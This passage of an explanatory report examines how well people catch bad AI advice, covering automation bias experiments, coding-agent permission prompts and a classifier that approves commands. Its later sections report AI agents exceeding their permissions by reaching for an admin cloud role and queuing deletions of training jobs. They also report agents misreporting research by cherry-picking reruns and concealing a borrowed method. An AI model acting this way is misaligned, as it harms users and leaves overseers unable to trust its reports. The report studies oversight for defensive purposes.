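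Proxy IQ could increase scrutiny of difficult votes if it sends them to portfolio managers who know the company, and if the bank uses the time it saves to study those votes. Rob Hardy, who used to run JPMorgan's stewardship team, told IPE that AI could take over the routine work but worried that it "could be an excuse to cut costs from stewardship teams". He wants fund managers to disclose which votes they automate, which ones people always review, and what triggers a review.

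The bank could also run a second model and have someone read the ballots on which the two disagree, much as clients with custom policies can compare their recommendations with the benchmark. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 recommendations are bad. If the second model is also wrong 5% of the time, but independently of the first, the two will disagree on about 95 ballots, including 47 or 48 of the bad ones. A reviewer who recognises three-quarters of the bad recommendations she reads would then have a catch rate of about 71%. If the second model instead repeats 40 of the first one's 50 mistakes, she will see only the other ten bad recommendations, and her catch rate will fall to 15%.

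## Experiments on making people check AI advice

The reviewer in the example with two models recognises three-quarters of the bad recommendations she reads, which is better than most people do in experiments on AI advice. Researchers in these experiments know which advice is wrong, often because they planted the errors. They can therefore measure the catch rate, the share of wrong advice that each person rejects, which voting records don't show.

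*EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had added errors to some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors.

The share of good advice the experts wrongly rejected (10%) matters as much as their catch rate (44%), because someone who rejected 44% of all ratings at random would have the same catch rate on average. In the earlier notation, c − f measures how well a person tells bad advice from good. It is zero on average for anyone who rejects at random, and 34 percentage points for the experts.

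Some of the first research on automation bias concerned aircraft cockpits. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues put 80 students in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer aid. The students with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who had only their instruments. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes caused by automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the aid did not flag. Most of the newer experiments count only errors of commission.

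### Expertise and training

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

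Experience protected people better against wrong AI advice in a smaller test. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI annotations, some of which marked an aneurysm that was not there. For the scans with these false marks, inexperienced readers reported nothing remarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it, while very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Experts can judge a marked spot directly, which may be easier than second-guessing the classification of a whole image. But with 30 readings in each group, the result depends on very few people.

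*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using language models, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

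If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the group with planted errors scored about 62% on the other three (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). Some physicians never consulted the chatbot and had no bad advice to reject, so this figure doesn't measure how often physicians caught the errors.

The trial shows that training does not make doctors immune to faulty AI advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it, or whether faulty advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

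People can also examine a case correctly and still approve the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had classified the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. An approval system that records only whether someone reviewed the evidence would not detect these errors.

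Doctors don't always trust an AI more than a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who were given a first opinion from an AI with those given one from a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had found. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms than human first readers did.

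### Why explanations often fail

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through each explanation an AI gives, though doing so should help an approver spot bad reasoning. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that view.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives figures that fit this account. With a plain display of the AI's advice, people rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice and 32.2% of the correct advice, so c − f was 11.6 points. With a richer display, they rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice and 22.6% of the correct advice, so c − f was 12.8 points. The drop in rejections of wrong advice could have been due to chance. The extra detail made people accept more advice without making them noticeably better at telling good from bad. Across the whole experiment, about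 two-thirds of the advice that people rejected was correct.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the AI explains its recommendation on our director with six board seats by listing the companies, with a link to each one's current board, a reviewer can discover in a minute or two that the director has left one of them. If the AI explains only that the director "may lack the capacity to serve effectively", the reviewer has to do nearly all the research herself, which takes longer than the two minutes that a small holding can justify.

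Showing people reasons against the AI's advice can also help, if it isn't done too often. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), showing these counter-explanations only when a user's trust was high reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing them every time helped less, and in one setting users with high trust did worse than with none, perhaps because people stopped reading them closely. Voting platforms that alert clients to every disputed item may have the same problem.

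### Deciding before seeing the advice

Once people have seen a recommendation, they may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. "Cognitive forcing" designs require people to do some thinking before they can proceed, for example by making them commit to an answer before they see the recommendation.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise their answer, others had to wait 30 seconds, and others had to click a button to see the suggestion.

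| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |

The forcing designs raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%, but many people who rejected the wrong suggestion then chose another wrong ingredient. Even with a forcing design, participants did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. Answering first was not significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the benefit may come from any interruption that gives people time to think.

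Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing designs and 56% without. Since the forcing designs did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, they must have done about five points worse when it was right. These are rough figures, but they suggest how the designs would perform with a better AI. If only 5% of the advice were wrong, accuracy would change by

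5% × 19 − 95% × 5 ≈ −3.8 points

A forcing design would then be worthwhile only if following bad advice did at least five times as much harm as ignoring good advice. That could easily be true of a merger vote but probably not of a routine vote to confirm the auditor. Participants also tended to like and trust a design less when it improved their decisions in cases where the AI was wrong.

Two newer experiments tested having doctors decide before seeing the AI's advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after making their own diagnosis. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who decided first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors without AI scored 75%. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and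 next steps. Deciding first added about a minute to the ten and a half minutes per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the trial shows how deciding first affects time and scores but not whether it helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, followed the doctors' answers. Doctors who decided first had pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. A firm that wants an independent second opinion should have the reviewer and the model each answer without access to the other's answer.

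*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, the physician saw the AI's answer with cited sources and could revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions (65%) in which they had been right and the AI was wrong. They rejected the AI's advice in 61 of the 171 decisions (36%) in which they had been wrong and the AI was right.

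The counts also imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by copying every answer than they did by checking. If the AI is more accurate than the approver and the approver can't tell when it is wrong, carefully reviewing every answer can make the results worse.

The experts in *EduPanel* could also revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's. They changed 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. People who have already formed a view seem hard to sway, whether the AI's advice is right or wrong.

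People may check AI text faster if they have first thought about the topic themselves. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day week. In one group, the AI would not draft text until the writer had stated a position and a supporting argument. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages on the same topic for mistakes, and half of the passages were flawed. The group that had to think first was about as accurate as the others but checked faster than people with an ordinary chatbot, and it took no longer over the two tasks combined. Quicker checking would let a fund manager check more ballots in the same time.

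The type of question people must answer also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing their reported mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, and asking both kinds of question brought no extra benefit and may have done harm. But participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so a firm that lets reviewers choose the procedure they find most useful could easily end up with a less effective one.

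### Showing evidence without a verdict

Another option is to never show the AI's conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), with people who rate the accuracy of AI-written sentences. AI companies use such ratings to train and evaluate their models. A second AI broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence level.

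This AI was correct on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. But its confidence was a good predictor of its mistakes. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was correct 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was correct 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be somewhat smaller on new ones.

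They then gave nine groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the sentences where it was unsure, while a tenth group worked unaided. Only one format improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. Raters who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 79.3% of the time when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the hidden verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

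Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help. A "debate" format, which gave raters a full argument for each side, neither helped nor hurt. It contained twice as much text as the next longest format, so many raters may have ignored it.

Raters who see evidence without a verdict have nothing to copy. The quotations can also be accurate and relevant even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. A further test combined a majority vote of raters who had this evidence with the AI's verdicts where it was confident. The combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than the AI or the raters alone.

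Showing evidence beside an AI's verdict can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who were initially right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. Physicians whom the AI had already persuaded might have been readier to see support in its citations, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. The percentages are imprecise with so few cases, but the gap is large.

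JPMorgan's earlier plan to receive proxy advisers' research without their recommendations resembled the evidence-only format. A pre-populated ballot instead shows the recommended vote first.

### Planted errors

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threat image projection, in which airport software adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of real luggage. Screeners receive feedback when they respond, which they would otherwise hardly ever get because real threats are rare. In the US, screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take extra training.

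Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that people, including trained radiologists and airport screeners, miss a larger share of targets as the targets become less common. Earlier researchers had tried making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, but none of these removed the effect.

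Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes. The students searched 250 ordinary images, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback on them. Some students also saw 50 extra images scattered among the ordinary ones. These always contained a T, and the students were told afterwards where it was. Others saw a block of 50 extra images, half with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the extra ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They spent about 8% longer on images without a T, plus the time the extra images took.

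Later experiments show the limits of the method. When students had to look for both a T and an O, and most of the planted targets were the same letter, the planting mainly helped them find that letter. The benefit also seemed to come less from the feedback than from students believing that targets were more common.

Suppose a fund manager plants 50 bad recommendations among 1,000 real ones, 50 of which are already bad. The share of bad recommendations rises from 5% to about 9.5%, which gives reviewers more reason to check. If they reject 30 of the 50 planted ones, the firm can estimate their catch rate at 60%, give or take 14 points. But the estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. If every planted error is a wrong count of board seats, reviewers could learn to check seat counts and overlook the terms of a merger. The software must also remove every planted error before the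 votes go out, or the firm will cast votes based on them.

The effect of rarity is also a reason to distrust the catch rates from other experiments, because most of those experiments give people wrong advice far more often than a good adviser would.

| Experiment | Share of AI advice that was wrong | What each person did |
|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | 25% | Two sets of 12 scored questions, about 15 minutes in all |
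| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | 50 mammograms |
| Trial of AI-trained physicians | 50% in the group with planted errors | Six cases in 75 minutes |
| Jain and colleagues | About 40% of the sentences where the AI was unsure | About 36 sentences |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 16 questions |

People have good reason to stay alert when one in four recommendations is wrong. If only one in a hundred is wrong, they will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. The evidence for this comes mostly from studies of people searching images, and reading recommendations may be different.

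### Answering for the decision

Making people accountable has had mixed results as a remedy for automatic approval. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested accountability on two groups and linked its benefit to whether people felt accountable. Wilkins, in an Arizona State University thesis, cites Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and Shah and Bliss (2017) as evidence that accountability improves performance.

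Making people accountable had less effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of the pilots accountable. This did not significantly change how well they performed. A later analysis of the same data linked checking to how accountable the pilots felt, rather than to whether the researchers had made them accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this doesn't show that a firm can increase checking with a policy. In another experiment, with a business dashboard, telling people that they were responsible for a decision did not make them check more, but telling them about errors in the system did.

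The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. The effect of accountability probably depends a great deal on what people have to justify. Fund managers are accountable for their votes, and many follow an adviser because that is easy to defend. A reviewer who has to justify every departure from the AI's advice, but never has to justify agreeing with it, has a similar reason to agree.

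Holding a reviewer accountable for accuracy would give her a better incentive, but someone has to know which of her decisions were wrong, and in proxy voting hardly anyone does. Planted errors would partly solve this problem, because the firm knows the right answer to each one and could score reviewers on them, as airports do.

### Whether the gains last

Nearly all of these results come from single-session experiments. The main exception is Jain and colleagues' work, in which people from the same pool of raters took part in several rounds. Unaided raters' average accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By then, showing raters evidence without a verdict no longer measurably changed their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence level made them less accurate than working alone.

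The benefit disappeared because the raters improved, which is better than if they had stopped paying attention. But it means a firm can't test a display once and leave it in place for years. The raters were also paid solely to find errors, whereas a fund manager's staff approve ballots alongside other duties, for months, and nearly always find nothing wrong.

Airport screening comes closer to those conditions, but Becker and colleagues note that airports have mainly used planted threats to train and monitor screeners. Their own evidence that planting threats improves detection comes from students in a laboratory.

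A large firm could run the missing experiment itself by randomly assigning half of 40 reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, and planting ten errors a month in each reviewer's work. After three months, each half would have faced 600 planted errors, enough to detect a ten-point difference in catch rates fairly reliably if the reviewers had similar ability. Continuing for a year would show whether the difference lasted after the new procedure became routine.

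## Human approval of AI agents' actions, code and research

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It can search files, write and run programs, and use websites, and it works until it judges the task finished or a person stops it. Many coding agents ask for permission as they work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that developers who use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Anthropic has also measured how often people refuse a dangerous request, which nobody has measured for proxy voting.

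### What the person sees

Suppose a developer at a fund manager asks Claude Code to fix the program that counts directors' board seats, which still shows six for our director. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, under the original default settings, the agent asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The developer sees the proposed command and can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about that kind of command.

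If the developer doesn't answer a permission request, the agent waits, whereas auto-submission sends in a ballot even if nobody has opened it. Waiting delays the fix the developer wants and prevents them from leaving the agent alone to work on a long task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers respond by switching the permission checks off.

A person can read a command without understanding what it will do. In one incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and an automated check stopped Claude when it tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A human approver would have had to know what that role permits. In another incident, an automated check stopped Claude when it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that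 would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

An "always allow" rule approves every later command that fits a pattern. It works like a custom voting policy, except that the pattern usually describes how a command begins, not what it does. A rule that allows one particular test program is narrow, but one that allows anything beginning with "python" covers every program the agent might write in Python, including one that deletes the fund manager's voting records.

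Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule by June 2026, a share growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It says 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules like the Python one, which it considers almost equivalent. If these are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allows almost any command. If they are percentages of rule-writers, about a quarter of all active users allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed entirely.

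### An approval rate of 97% and a catch rate of 14%

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. The figure was 93% when Anthropic first launched its automated alternative, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. If people had used allow-rules mainly to filter out harmless requests, the remaining requests should have been riskier and the approval rate should have fallen. It may have risen because Claude now makes fewer bad requests or because people have become less careful. The two figures also may not cover the same users.

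To find out how often people catch a bad request, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic then ran the same commands through the automated check, a classifier that looks for destructive or irreversible actions and actions outside the user's own environment.

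| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier's catch rate was 89%. Requiring a tester's approval as well would have raised it only to 89.6%, because testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they should have refused about 16. Six is a small number, but the gap suggests that commands the classifier misses tend to look harmless to people too.

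Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. By that point, the dangerous command made up at most 2% of the requests they had seen. Errors were far more common in the experiments on AI advice, so those experiments may overstate how many errors people catch when errors are rare. The Anthropic result supports that suspicion, although fatigue could also have caused the decline.

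Developers working on a real project might do better than the testers because they have their own code to lose, or worse because nobody is evaluating them. More importantly, the announcement omits how many safe commands the testers or the classifier rejected. The classifier can't be blocking nearly everything, though, because the payroll company Gusto found that only about 10% of its sessions included any block.

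People review some requests more carefully than others. Claude can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Not every rejection means the user caught a mistake, because a developer may send back a sound plan to add a detail. A plan also contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files. But users who approved plans by reflex would not reject this many. Plans are also written in ordinary language and arrive when it is still easy to change course.

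### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more. In its early 2026 study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic reported that new Claude Code users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Interruptions rose with experience from about 5% to about 9% of Claude's turns, the stretches of work between a user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed.

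That would be better-aimed scrutiny, much like a fund manager that lets a custom policy handle routine ballots and studies the mergers. But the increase in interruptions could also come simply from greater use of automatic approval. A developer who approves every action doesn't need to interrupt, because she can refuse the next request. Suppose people interrupt only in sessions with automatic approval, and equally often whatever their experience. Doubling the share of those sessions from 20% to 40% would then double the interruption rate from 5% to 10%, which is close to what Anthropic observed. The assumption is too extreme to be true, but it shows that the rate could rise this much without experienced users being any more watchful. Some of the change may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach their 750th session.

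Interruptions also stop different mistakes than permission requests do. If the agent starts rewriting the whole program when it only had to correct the seat count, the developer can stop it after a minute and lose little. But if it runs a command that deletes a database, the deletion may be over before she has read the command. She can only interrupt if she is watching, and while the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

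The experienced users' habits are probably an improvement for catching mistakes of direction, but they remove the only human check before an action that could be a sudden and irreversible mistake. However, that check caught only about one in seven such mistakes in Anthropic's own test.

### Taking the person out of routine approvals

Anthropic responded to its results by handing most approvals to the classifier. This "auto mode" became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans on August 14, 2026, and in October the company announced that it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps. Actions the classifier allows go ahead without a prompt. When it blocks an action, Claude usually tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. While auto mode is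 on, Claude Code also ignores allow-rules as broad as the Python one, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

Letting a classifier approve commands is the opposite of the ban on auto-submission that the SEC considered. The case for doing so is strong when the commands are routine. A person who catches 5% of dangerous commands late in a session adds very little protection, and fatigue doesn't affect the classifier.

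Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, that alone would lower the auto-mode rate. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping.

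The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may do that better once the routine requests are gone. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and the classifier blocks nine of those ten along with 1% of the safe ones. Nearly half of the blocked commands would be dangerous, compared with one in a hundred of all commands, so a person who reviewed only the blocked ones should have less trouble with the problem of rarity. As the system is designed, though, many blocked commands never reach a person, and nobody reviews the dangerous command that the classifier missed.

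### Approving the finished code

As permission requests disappear, people approve work at the end of the job instead. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that someone reviews before merging it into the main program. At the robotics company Nuro, agents work overnight and leave pull requests for people to review in the morning. Anthropic says that users of auto mode at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests than other users, though this may be because heavier users are more likely to adopt it. If a team produces 25% more pull requests and spends the same number of hours on review, each one gets 20% less time on average.

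The reviewer of a pull request sees what changed in the code but not the steps the agent took to change it. If the agent copied the fund manager's voting records to an outside website while testing the seat counter, the edits might not show it. But the reviewer can run the code, which she can't do with a voting recommendation. She can try the repaired seat counter on ten directors whose boards she already knows, and learn more in five minutes than by reading the code for an hour. Tests like this find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.

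AI agents' work still needs human review. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models in November 2026 on tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Two research papers and the people who could judge them

Research is harder to approve than code because running it again doesn't show whether it answered the question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble what a model for tabular data can handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000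 worth of model use and GPU time to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and so knew the questions unusually well, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering, including fixing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and supplying a script that reproduced their results. But the original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them within hours, and then defended a negative result with most of their model-use budget unspent.

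These reviewers had spent months on the same questions and had their own answers. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, saw that the agent had tried a few signals that failed and concluded too quickly that no such signal could work. Nguyen also recognised how much of the paper repeated earlier work, which a reader with only the write-up would first have to find.

Kirgis and colleagues also let the agents send drafts to another AI that saw only the paper and the conference's review form. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts did. In the paper on tables, for instance, it pointed out that six failed statistics did not prove the general claim. But it listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones and usually rated the papers "weak rejects". The agents responded by adding caveats. When a more lenient AI reviewing tool recommended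 accepting their early drafts, the agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

Two bad papers can't show whether the AI reviewer or the human reviewers would have recognised a good one. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon reach runaway self-improvement. They have published the reviews so that others can judge. The specific faults the reviewers described are serious enough that bias is unlikely to explain both rejections.

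Ordinary peer review would have been a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite two occasions when NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. So a single acceptance from reviewers without special knowledge of the question is weak evidence that a paper is good.

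The best-qualified reviewers had already done the work themselves. People delegate research to an agent to avoid spending months on a question, but those who skip those months also miss much of what made these reviewers good. Even these reviewers took days to grade carefully, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

### Write-ups that oversold the result

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model. The benchmark was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and at equal training time the part of the method that counted achieved only 15% of the gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

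Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the good ones. If scores vary normally around a fixed mean, the best of five runs will on average beat that mean by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the best of ten by about 1.5, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work.

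Epoch's researchers could see all this because they had the agents' transcripts. In one, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). The researchers also had the human method's score, the training times, and the starting code. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a method based on the human one, which it had probably seen in its training data. Its submission didn't mention the human method, but the model had searched the starting code for that method's name. Someone with only the write-up might have mistaken the rediscovered method for a new idea and approved it.

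Kirgis and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in their agents' logs and found no significant cases. Their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In a further run, they gave one of their questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had left out its reruns at Epoch, and it too reported a negative finding honestly. The model may have behaved differently because Epoch had asked for a higher score, while Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a paper that reviewers would accept. There were too few runs to be sure, but an approver shouldn't assume that a model that reported honestly on one project will do so on the next.

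Logs are long, and reading them uses up some of the time the agent saved. Software may do part of the checking. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested AI systems that look for errors in studies of public policy. On papers with a single error to find, the systems' catch rate rose from around 30% in early 2025 to 99% for the best system in July 2026. False alarms were measured with a different model, so there is no matching figure for how often the best system wrongly rejects good work. The test was also limited to errors that fit a list of known types. Nguyen's main objection might well be on such a list, but "nobody needed to know this" is harder to define as an error. Even if a system found nearly every definable mistake, people would still have to decide whether the work was worth doing, which is what Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers were best at.

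### When the proposer writes the case for approval

AI agents argue for their recommendations in their write-ups, as proxy advisers do in their reports. Anyone who relies on the write-up lets the agent choose the evidence, which matters more if the agent is very good at arguing.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across nearly 19,000 text conversations. People in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

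The AI was more persuasive mostly because it made more claims, averaging about 37 checkable ones per conversation. The number of claims predicted how far each kind of persuader moved opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

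This makes approval less reliable, because an argument helps an approver only if it is more persuasive for good proposals than for bad ones. In the earlier example, a careful approver rejected 30 of 50 bad recommendations and 10 of 950 good ones. Suppose long, fluent arguments now persuade her to drop a third of her rejections, regardless of merit. She then rejects 20 bad recommendations and about seven good ones. The share of bad recommendations she catches falls from 60% to 40%, but her employer would be unlikely to notice because her overall approval rate rises only from 96% to 97.3%.

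Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk, but they did not study approvals. Their participants gave opinions on public policy, with no right answer to find and no duty to check anything, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. An engineer reviewing a pull request, by contrast, can run the code. Knowing more about the issue gave participants some protection, but not much. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. The original authors in Kirgis and colleagues' study knew far more about their subject than these participants did, and dense writing only irritated them.

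One of the experiments suggests that limiting how much an AI can write would help. When the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and messages of about 50 words, it made about 12 claims per conversation and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A firm could similarly limit an agent to a short case, with the evidence for each claim attached. This would remove the AI's advantage over people, but the AI would still be persuasive, because those debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points. Waiting before approving might also help, since the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. However, nobody measured the effect after a day or a week, and most approvals could not wait longer than that.

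### What Microsoft and OpenAI require

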